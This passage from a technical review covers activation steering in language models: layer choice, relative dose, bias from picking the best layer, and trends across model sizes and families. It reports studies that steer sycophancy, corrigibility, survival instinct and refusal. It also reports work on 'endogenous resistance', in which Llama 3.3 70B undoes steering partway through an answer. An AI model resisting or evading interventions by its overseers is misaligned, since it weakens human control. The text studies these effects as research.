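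Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ for prompt $i$, Norm is the model's final rescaling, $W_U$ is the output projection, and $t_i$ is the correct next token. The bracket equals 1 if $t_i has the highest score of all tokens $w$, and 0 otherwise. $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts that the model would answer correctly if it skipped every layer after $\ell$. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the share for 831 small sums such as "2 + 5 =" was zero up to layer 19, then rose to 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23.

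The argument for using this score to predict steering is that the output projection treats the state and the added vector almost separately. If $C$ stands for the final rescaling and projection, and $d$ is the steering vector, then

$$C(h_\ell+d)\approx C(h_\ell)+C(d)$$

The vector raises a token's score if $C(d)$ is high for that token. This reasoning leaves out the effect of the remaining layers, so it should work best close to the output.

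A model's earlier layers can hold information that the output projection can't yet read. Billa trained a small network to correct the intermediate states of Gemma 2 2B before the projection. For sequences such as the days of the week, this recovered the right answer for more than 90% of prompts at layer 5, where the projection alone recovered none. A simpler trained classifier separated the groups of prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer. But steering the sequence prompts at the layer where that classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Being able to read a concept from a layer is therefore poor evidence that steering will work there.

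Across 24 pairs of concepts, a pair's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ in a model predicted its largest steering effect well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, which hardly respond to steering. The score was also useful for choosing layers. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest score gave at least 99.7% of the best effect at any of the 26 layers for four of five groups of prompts. This rule failed on geography, where the highest score was at the last layer, but it succeeded there too when the last layer was excluded. For these tasks, however, the score was only modestly better than always steering at the second-to-last layer, which would have given between 79% and 100% of the best effect in all five groups.

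Testing every layer worked much better than the usual rule of steering at the middle layer. Billa built a vector from prompts whose answer was Paris and prompts whose answer was London, then tried to change London answers to Paris. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the middle layer (13) had no effect on the sample completions, while steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, steering had no effect at layer 8 of 16 but worked at layer 13. An experimenter who steered only at the middle layer would have seen no effect in either model, and might have concluded that small models do not respond to this kind of steering.

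The diagnostic does not explain every case. In Llama 3.1 8B, Billa's score for facts and sums stayed at zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the model's depth, but Raj found that behaviours such as sycophancy were easiest to steer at 39% to 52% of the depth of the instruct version. One likely reason is that later layers still have to turn a tendency to agree into a particular word, while a vector pointing at "Paris" needs no such conversion. Billa tested the score only on single-token answers.

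Other rules choose a layer based on the examples used to build the vector. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, gives higher scores to layers where the examples with and without the behaviour separate well and where the differences between paired examples point the same way. These criteria are close to the two measurements that Braun and colleagues linked to reliable steering. TopoSteer gives higher scores to layers where the pair differences are widely spread, measured by the total length of the shortest set of lines connecting them all. So more variation between examples can lower a layer's score under LayerNavigator and raise it under TopoSteer.

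Nguyen and colleagues compared these rules in five models, choosing one, two and three layers in each. One version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but another version beat it in only seven. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering at a single layer raised the average probability of the intended answer from 85.2% to between 85.6% and 85.9% under every rule, including random choice. Because the results are so mixed, an experimenter still has to steer at the candidate layers to find out which one works.

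### Fractional depth and relative dose

Testing every layer in two models raises the question of which layers to compare. The usual answer is fractional depth. With layers numbered from 0, layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers has the fractional depth

$$\delta_\ell=\frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

Layer 13 is at a relative depth of 0.42 in a 32-layer model and 0.48 in a 28-layer one, if we divide the layer index by $L - 1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Some studies divide by $L$ instead, which changes the value slightly.

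Comparing layers by number can reverse a conclusion. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 models with individual features from sparse autoencoders and counted those that failed to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points at any coefficient up to 20.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Features that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
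| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |

The larger model looks easier to steer when the two models are compared at layer 20, and Khan and colleagues draw that conclusion for equal layer numbers. But it looks harder to steer when both are compared at about 85% of their depth.

The strength of the push complicates this comparison further, because a coefficient of 20 may be a large push at one layer and a small one at another. Relative dose puts the two on the same scale:

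$$\eta=|\alpha|\,\frac{\|v\|}{r_\ell}$$

Here $\|v\|$ is the length of the steering vector and $r_\ell$ is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at layer $\ell$. An invented example shows how much one coefficient can vary in effect:

| | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector | 4 | 4 |
| Coefficient | 2 | 2 |
| Length added to the stream | 8 | 8 |
| Typical length of the stream | 20 | 100 |
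| Relative dose | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The dose is five times as large at layer 8 as at layer 24. This matters because each layer rescales the stream before using it, so later layers respond mainly to its direction. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, the push turns the stream by about 22 degrees at layer 8 and about 5 degrees at layer 24. An experimenter who kept the coefficient at 2 might conclude that layer 24 is hard to steer, but an equal dose there would require a coefficient of 10.

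Real models differ widely in how fast the stream grows. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it covers, the stream grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B Base. CAA vectors are differences between activations, so they may also get longer at later layers, which can offset part of this growth. Vectors rescaled to a fixed length do not offset any of it.

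*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes this effect in experiments that changed the tense and aspect of verbs. Llama 8B needed much smaller steering coefficients than Qwen 7B, and the best coefficient tended to rise with depth in both. Residual stream vectors were generally longer in Qwen and grew with depth in both models, which would account for both patterns. Usman's pilot has the same weakness because it added a vector of the same length in both Qwen 3.5 models, so the doses were equal only if the two models' residual stream vectors were equally long at layer 23.

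Steering with sparse autoencoder features shows how large such differences in scale can be. A coefficient of 5 strongly steers the text of GPT-2 small and Pythia 70M towards a chosen topic, such as medicine or finance, but has no visible effect in Gemma 3 1B. The autoencoder's non-zero activations average about 280 in Gemma 3 1B, roughly 160 times the average in GPT-2 small. Multiplying the coefficient by the ratio of the two averages gives about 790, which for medical text achieves 97% of the gain from the best coefficient found by direct search. The same correction achieves at least 99% of the best gain in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Much of the apparent disagreement between these models therefore comes from unmatched activation scales, although the models are all small and the tests concern topics, not safety behaviours.

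Two experiments with matched doses can still differ. Luo and colleagues' comparison showed that vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. The average stream length also depends on which tokens the experimenter includes. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) averages only over the tokens that receive the vector, so unusually long stream vectors elsewhere in the text don't distort the dose.

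Very large steering coefficients are uninformative at any layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the combined output of the later layers stays within a fixed limit however large the coefficient becomes, because those layers rescale their input. With a large enough coefficient, the added vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, so the model's output hardly depends on the prompt.

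### The error from reporting the best layer

A sweep over all layers shows where steering seems to work, but the result at the best layer overstates how well it works. Suppose a vector has no effect at any of 32 layers, and the experimenter measures the change in probability at each layer with a standard error of 0.02. A test with 50 questions has about this error if the change has a standard deviation of 0.14 across questions.

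Each of the 32 measurements is correct on average, but chance pushes some above zero and others below. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 32 lies on average 2.07 standard errors above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best layer}]\approx 2.07\times 0.02\approx 0.04$$

The experimenter would report a gain of about four percentage points from a vector that has no effect. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would not reliably prevent this mistake, because the interval for the best layer would lie entirely above zero in 56% of such sweeps.

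Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector raised the probability by 0.26, so a bias of 0.04 would matter little there, but it could account for most of a reported gain of 0.05. The bias also grows with the number of layers, from about 0.035 with 16 layers to 0.049 with 80, so a deeper model will tend to look slightly more steerable than a shallower one even if neither responds to the vector.

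In practice the errors at different layers are not independent. The experimenter usually asks the same questions at every layer, so an unusually easy set of questions raises all the results together. Neighbouring layers also have similar residual streams. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a causal effect spread over adjacent layers, and the experimenters therefore steered a block of five layers at once. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected result for the best layer becomes

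$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best layer}]\approx 2.07\times 0.02\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the errors at different layers have a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls from 0.04 to 0.02, because the shared part of the error moves every layer up or down together and doesn't affect which layer scores highest. In a real model, errors are probably more strongly correlated between neighbouring layers than between distant ones. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent groups, with identical results inside each group, the bias would be about 0.03.

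When the effect is real, the bias from picking the best-scoring layer also depends on how much the layers differ. If one layer is far better than the rest, the experimenter will nearly always choose it, and the bias almost disappears. If five layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate the effect by about 0.02.

The experimenter can remove this bias by choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another. In the example with no true effect, the chosen layer's measured effect would average zero on the second set, because its luck on the first set does not carry over. The bias returns if the experimenter chooses another layer after seeing the second result. The coefficient, the scoring method and the version of the vector also need to be chosen on the first set, since picking the best of several produces the same kind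 of bias. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a possible bias from choosing a layer by its favourable results.

### A full sweep with a frozen choice

Raj's study of four models and seven behaviours combines a sweep, a measure of dose and a final test on fresh questions. The behaviours are sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj split each behaviour's questions into separate sets for building the vector, choosing the settings and testing them. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions in these sets, while corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68.

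The procedure had four steps.

1. Raj built a vector for every behaviour at every layer and gave all seven vectors at a layer the same length.
2. On the second set of questions, Raj tried coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer and found the layer where the two results differed most. Raj then tested a window of nine layers around it with coefficients from −2 to 2, and chose the layer with the largest combined gain from steering up and steering down.
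3. At that layer, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest gain that kept the loss of general ability within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
4. Raj then froze the layer and coefficient and tested them on the third set of questions and on new ability questions.

The best layers fell in a narrow band within each model, but the band was in a different place in Qwen2.5.

| Model | Total layers | Layers chosen | Fractional depth |
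|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Fractional depth makes these layers comparable, but it does not predict the best layer in a new model. In both Llama 2 and Mistral, most behaviours worked best at a depth of 0.42. In Qwen2.5, that depth is about layer 11, six layers before the earliest one Raj chose. All four models have seven or eight billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference.

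Because the sweep used the same coefficients at every layer, some of the differences between layers may come from differences in dose. In a separate test, Raj held the relative dose at 0.20 at seven depths in each model, steered one behaviour and measured the change in the other six. The average size of this side effect was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Depth therefore matters even at equal doses, at least for side effects.

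The frozen choices worked almost as well on new questions. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and non-zero coefficient, the gains on the second and third sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. The average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for choosing and 0.124 on the new ones, so selection inflated the average by only about 0.001. Individual gains differed more between the two sets, by 0.019 on average. The effects were therefore real for these models and this kind of question.

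Preserving general ability was harder. Raj measured it with MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation for a short description). A coefficient was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the allowed drop on all three. If no useful coefficient met this condition, Raj left the model unsteered. A steered setting passed the final test if its gain was clearly above zero on new questions and its ability scores again stayed within the allowed drop.

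| Budget for lost accuracy | Settings with steering, out of 56 | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rate leaves out the settings with no steering. As a share of all 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, surviving settings make up 16%, 71% and 77%. At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered settings still changed the behaviour as intended, so nearly all the failures were on the ability tests.

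Some of those failures may be due to noise in the tests. If steering changed 5% of the answers on 1,500 questions, with as many new correct answers as new mistakes, the lower end of the interval would be about one point below zero. A setting that did no net harm would therefore fail the one-point budget about half the time. Raj also acknowledges that the strict budget may be too sensitive to the limited number of questions.

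Models that passed the three ability tests still got worse at other tasks. With the settings for the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and more so at higher relative doses (rank correlation 0.82).

To check whether the behaviour vectors mattered, Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with 20 vectors from each of the three kinds of control described earlier. The behaviour vectors had an average gain of 0.124. The controls averaged between −0.011 and 0.014, depending on the model and the kind of control.

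| Control | Real vectors that beat about 97.5% of the controls |
|---|---|
| Random, same length | 96% |
| Random, same disturbance on unrelated prompts | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 72% |

Shuffled labels were again the hardest control to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where only 53% of the real vectors passed. With 20 vectors per comparison, Raj treats these percentages as descriptive rather than as a formal test. The averages near zero combine steering up with steering down, so a general disturbance that raised the score in both cases would largely cancel out.

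Raj tested how far the multiple-choice gains carried over to free text by giving each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, using the settings for the three-point budget. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, with no information about which model or setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
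|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering either way increased hallucination. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgements. The averages also leave out 12 of the 288 prompt sets, all 12 from Llama 3.1, because the steered model kept writing without finishing its answer. Raj had chosen every layer and coefficient by the multiple-choice score, so another layer might have worked better for free text.

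## Comparing sizes within one family

Raj's four models all have seven or eight billion parameters, so comparing them doesn't show how steering changes with size. To measure that, researchers steer models of different sizes from one family. These share most of their training recipe and data, so a steady trend across them gives some basis for predicting how a still larger one would behave. But two such series showed opposite trends. Steering became weaker with size in Llama 2 and somewhat stronger in Pythia, an older family of base models.

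### What changes along with size

Adding parameters to a model also changes other properties, such as its depth or width. Llama 2 goes from 32 layers and a width of 4,096 in the 7B model to 80 layers and a width of 8,192 in the 70B. In Gemma 2, the 27B model has three times the parameters of the 9B but only 46 layers to the 9B's 42. A trend across model sizes could therefore come mainly from depth in one family and from width in another.

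Width alone can change the relative dose. If the numbers in the residual stream keep the same typical magnitude, doubling the width increases the stream's norm by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a vector of fixed norm gives a relative dose about 29% lower. Depth changes how many layers process the vector after the experimenter adds it.

Larger models also behave differently before any steering. They usually answer more factual questions correctly, and a larger chat model may already refuse nearly every harmful request, so steering can't raise its refusal rate on those requests much.

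Training can also differ between sizes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, point out that each size of Qwen3 comes from a separate training run. A trend across sizes therefore also reflects any differences in data and recipe between runs. A developer may also change the later training of chat models between sizes or releases.

### Refusal in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. Each test question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and two possible replies, one of them a refusal. They built a CAA vector at every layer and rescaled each one to the vectors' average length. They added these vectors to every token, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the refusal rate changed.

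The largest effect at any layer fell as the models grew. In all three models, steering worked best at about 0.4 of the depth. Ali and colleagues summarised the decline with a fitted curve, where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

| Parameters | Peak effect according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.21 |
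| 13 billion | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | 0.08 |
| 700 billion | 0.08 |

The curve cannot hold below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it gives a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible. For large models it is almost flat. Nearly all of the decline happens between 7B and 13B, and by this curve a 700B model would be as easy to steer as the 70B one. So even if the curve were right, it would not support the claim that steering keeps getting weaker as models grow.

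These data also can't test the curve. It has three adjustable constants, so it can usually be made to pass through three points whether or not its shape is right. A parabola in the logarithm of size passes through the same values at 7B, 13B and 70B, and it predicts an effect of 0.54 at 400 billion parameters. That prediction is hardly credible, but the three models can't rule it out. The downward order is also weak evidence, because three effects that differed only by chance would decrease with model size one time in six.

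The bias from reporting the best layer does not explain the decline, since it slightly favours deeper models.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but their curve fits this idea poorly. At 0.4 of the depth, about 19 layers remain in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. From 7B to 13B, the model gains five later layers and the effect drops by 0.12. From 13B to 70B, it gains 24 and the effect drops by only 0.01. If later layers do weaken the vector, the size of the drop depends on more than how many there are.

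Differences in the starting rate of refusal could produce the same decline. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may already have pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal. If that training had pushed the larger models closer to the maximum, the same change in logits would change their refusal probabilities less. Suppose steering lowers the logit difference by 1 in two hypothetical models. One that starts with a refusal probability of 0.80 falls to 0.60, and one that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.87. These drops of 0.20 and 0.08 nearly match the curve's values for 7B and 70B, even though steering has the same effect on the logits of both hypothetical models.

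### Factual concepts in Pythia

Billa steered five Pythia models on 23 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. As in the Paris and London test, Billa added each pair's vector to prompts where the target answer was wrong, then measured how much the target's probability rose.

| Measure | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
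| Mean of each pair's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Pairs with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Billa describes the steering effect as growing about 3.4 times from the smallest model to the largest, which is correct for those two models. However, the 410M model had the highest average, and there is no overall rise if the 160M model is excluded. The per-layer diagnostic $A_{\text{lin}}$ grew more regularly, then levelled off between 2.8B and 6.9B. Billa calls a pair steerable when $A_{\text{lin}}$ exceeds 0.1, so the growing number of "steerable" pairs is not a direct count of successful steering.

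The averages also combine concepts that respond very differently to steering. In Gemma 2 2B, where Billa lists every pair, steering raised the target's probability by 0.198 for continents but had no measurable effect for ancient versus modern. A few newly responsive concepts could therefore produce most of a rise in the average.

Larger models may also be easier to steer on these questions because they can answer more of them correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 on those it got wrong. A vector for "Europe" can have little effect in a model that has not learned which countries are in Europe. Refusal is different because all three Llama 2 chat models were trained to refuse.

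### Why the two trends differ

The two series differ in almost everything that could affect a trend.

| | Llama 2 series | Pythia series |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 7B to 70B | 160M to 6.9B |
| Training | Chat models | Base models |
| Target | Refusal | Factual concepts |
| Starting probability of the target | Probably high | Probably low, since the target answer is wrong |
| Length of the vector | Rescaled to an average | Left as computed |

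The two results can both be true because Pythia ends at about the size where Llama 2 begins. Steering could become stronger up to 7 billion parameters and weaker after that. The other differences could produce opposite trends even at equal sizes. More knowledge would strengthen steering towards factual answers, while more thorough refusal training would leave less room to steer refusal upwards. Neither experiment changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

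In a third series, Wu and colleagues steered base versions of Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B towards concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. With the raw vector, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, steering raised the probability of the target's first token more in each larger model. But the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's, with no clear relation to model size. The relative strength of the steering therefore differed considerably between models, which could have affected the comparison.

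They then controlled the relative dose and changed the score. The new score was the log-probability of words for the target concept minus that of words for a paired concept (for example, Tokyo when the target was Paris). A concept passed if its own vector raised this score, the paired concept's vector lowered it and random vectors did neither. In an early test, they used eight concepts, a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and a vector equal in length to the stream. In the main test, they used 24 concepts, chose the layer and dose using three-quarters of them, and then measured the rest.

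| Model | Pass rate, fixed layer and dose | Pass rate, chosen layer and dose | Mean effect, chosen layer and dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

Among the same five models, the larger ones seemed easier to steer under the raw method and harder under the fixed layer and dose. The main test showed no clear trend. The mean effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

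Even that interval is too narrow for a claim about size in general. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives a slope of 0.30 per doubling, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.3. The effect drops by 10.3 from 1.7B to 4B and rises by 6.3 from 4B to 8B. Differences that large would hide a trend of 0.3 per doubling, or a much larger one in either direction.

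Unequal doses only partly explained the apparent rise. When Wu and colleagues kept the raw vectors and the fixed layer but used the new score, the trend was no longer significant. Correcting any one of the dose, the score or the choice of settings was enough to remove it. In their main test, every model did best at 0.8 of the depth, the deepest layer searched, so the best layer may be even later.

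Wu and colleagues' results show that a trend can appear in raw units and disappear under better measurement. The earlier Llama 2 and Pythia trends need the same check, because both series did not match the relative dose and scored changes in probability. The results do not show that either trend is an artefact, because Wu and colleagues did not steer refusal or test either family at several sizes.

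### Comparisons at larger sizes

A comparison of two OLMo 2 models agrees with the Llama 2 result. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered the 7B and 32B models towards four unwanted behaviours: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that contradict a supplied text. They built the vectors for each behaviour in four ways, giving 16 combinations, and had the models write up to 256 tokens. Their score combined how strongly the text showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was.

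The 7B model scored significantly higher in eight combinations and the 32B in two, while six were inconclusive. The 7B model also had the higher average when only the strength of the behaviour counted. Stronger steering mostly shortened the 7B model's answers and lengthened the 32B model's.

The doses may have been unequal in this experiment too. Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten coefficients for both models and steered at all layers at once, so a deeper model receives more additions. Steering at every layer also tests something different from steering at one. They limit their conclusion about size to this family, and two models are too few to distinguish a trend from an ordinary difference between two training runs.

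Wu and colleagues extended their own test to models of up to 72 billion parameters. Within three families, the mean effects were as follows.

| Family | Mean effect by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0; 70B: 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0; 27B: 22.9 |
| Qwen3, largest two | 14B: 13.1; 32B: 4.9 |

The effect is clearly above zero in every model, so concept steering still works at 70B. It is much weaker in the largest Llama and Qwen3 models, but not in the largest Gemma. Some of the drop may come from a coarser search for good settings. Wu and colleagues tried only two layers and three doses for models of 24B and above, compared with three layers and five doses for smaller ones, so they were more likely to miss the best combination. They also ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision, but a check on Qwen3 32B found similar effects at 8-bit (4.9) and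 normal precision (4.3). For these reasons they claim only that steering has an effect at these sizes, not that the effect declines.

Results from models above 70B are hard to interpret when they don't come from a size series. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot on Qwen 3.5 122B that used a direction trained to predict which option the model would prefer. The predictions were slightly more accurate than in Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.87. But steering along the direction shifted choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. No layer scanned came close to the Gemma result, and larger steering coefficients did not help.

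The two models differ in developer and architecture as well as size. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion for any one token, so it is larger than Gemma 3 27B in total parameters but smaller in parameters used per token. The paper notes that steering along a single direction tends to be weaker in mixture-of-experts models and draws no further conclusion from the pilot.

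Steering can also work in a leading commercial model. Billa cites work by Anthropic in which vectors for emotion concepts changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has not published that model's parameter count, so nobody can plot the result on a curve of steering effect against model size.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A larger model might also correct the effects of steering in the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered each answer towards an irrelevant topic with a sparse autoencoder feature. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the experimenters added a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake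 and explained probability, although the steering was still active.

An answer counted as a recovery if it explicitly started again and another language model, acting as judge, scored the last attempt higher than the first. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 answers. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 each recovered in less than 1%. The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those cases. No other model restarted in more than 1.2%.

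This comparison matched steering strength better than most do. For each feature in each model, McKenzie and colleagues looked for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. This calibration made a large difference. When they used the same strength for all features in the 70B model, recovery never exceeded 1.0%, because some features had little effect and others reduced the text to nonsense.

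Several controls support the finding that steering causes these recoveries. Without steering, the five models never restarted in 7,892 answers. Four other judge models rescored a sample of 1,000 responses, and all ranked the 70B model highest. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a 3.6% recovery rate in that model, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, but switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce it.

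McKenzie and colleagues ran two further tests to separate noticing the error from staying on topic afterwards. First, they gave the unsteered 70B model the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions, so the model can notice the problem by reading its own text, without detecting the added vector. Second, they compared the text that followed a natural correction with a steered continuation of an on-topic passage of the same length. The text after a correction had an average relevance score of 54.5 and the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 when there was no passage. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement after a correction, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

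Most of these controls used only the 70B model. They provide considerable evidence about how that model recovers, but very little about why the smaller models rarely do. McKenzie and colleagues state that they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. Four of the five models had almost no recoveries, so the apparent effect of size depends on a single large model. Increasing the size of Gemma 2 from 2B to 27B did not raise the recovery rate to 1%. The two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so they may differ in further training as well as size.

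Training can change how often a model restarts. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction, and it restarted more often as the share of such examples grew. The proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same, but the overall recovery rate rose because there were more attempts. Some of the gap between the 8B and 70B models could therefore reflect how often their training data contained phrases such as "wait, that's not right". The count also leaves out any model that returns to the topic without saying so.

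The choice of layer gives the 70B model another possible advantage.

| Model | Steered layer | Depth | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 41% | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 48% | 24 |

McKenzie and colleagues aimed to steer at about 60% of each model's depth. The autoencoder for the 70B model came from layer 50, close to that target, but they steered at layer 33 because the results there were clearer. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance, which would favour the 70B model in the comparison. In Gemma 2 27B they tried layers 22 and 34 and kept the one with more recoveries. That choice favoured the 27B model, so its low recovery rate is more convincing. To check whether the gap between the two Llama models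 depends on depth, an experimenter could also steer the 8B model at layer 13 and the 70B model at layer 48, then compare the two models at matching fractional depths.

The recoveries also cannot explain the weaker steering in the Llama 2 series, because Ali and colleagues scored a choice between two fixed replies. Their models could not begin a wrong answer and then correct it.

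## Comparing model families

McKenzie and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with Gemma 2 27B, which differ in family as well as size. An experimenter can remove the size difference by choosing models with about the same number of parameters, but models from different families still differ in many other ways.

### Why models of equal size differ

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on dozens of models and listed the design of each. The table below compares six of those with 6.9 to 9 billion parameters.

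| Model | Layers | Stream width | Attention heads per layer | Vocabulary | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 50,432 | 0.3 trillion |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 32,000 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128,256 | Over 15 trillion |
| Falcon 3 7B | 28 | 3,072 | 12 | 131,072 | 14 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 28 | 152,064 | 18 trillion |
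| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 16 | 256,128 | 8 trillion |

Training data probably matters most, because a steering vector can only use distinctions that the model has learned. Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 60 times as many tokens as Pythia 6.9B, and on different texts.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary is eight times the size of Llama 2's, so a word that is one token in Gemma 2 may be two or three in Llama 2. An experimenter who scores only the first token of an answer may therefore be scoring a whole word in Gemma 2 but only part of it in Llama 2.

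Attention also differs between the models. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which collect different information from earlier tokens. In Pythia and Llama 2 7B, every head computes its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to find and copy that information. In the other four models, groups of heads share keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. This difference could affect any method that steers a model through particular heads.

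Depth determines how many layers process an added vector, and post-training (everything after the first long training run) shapes behaviours such as refusal. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat have the same architecture, but Meta trained only the chat version to refuse. Two model families usually differ in all these respects, so comparing them can show that they respond differently without showing why.

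### DoLa outside its original family

Da Silva and colleagues tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had each used only a few models.

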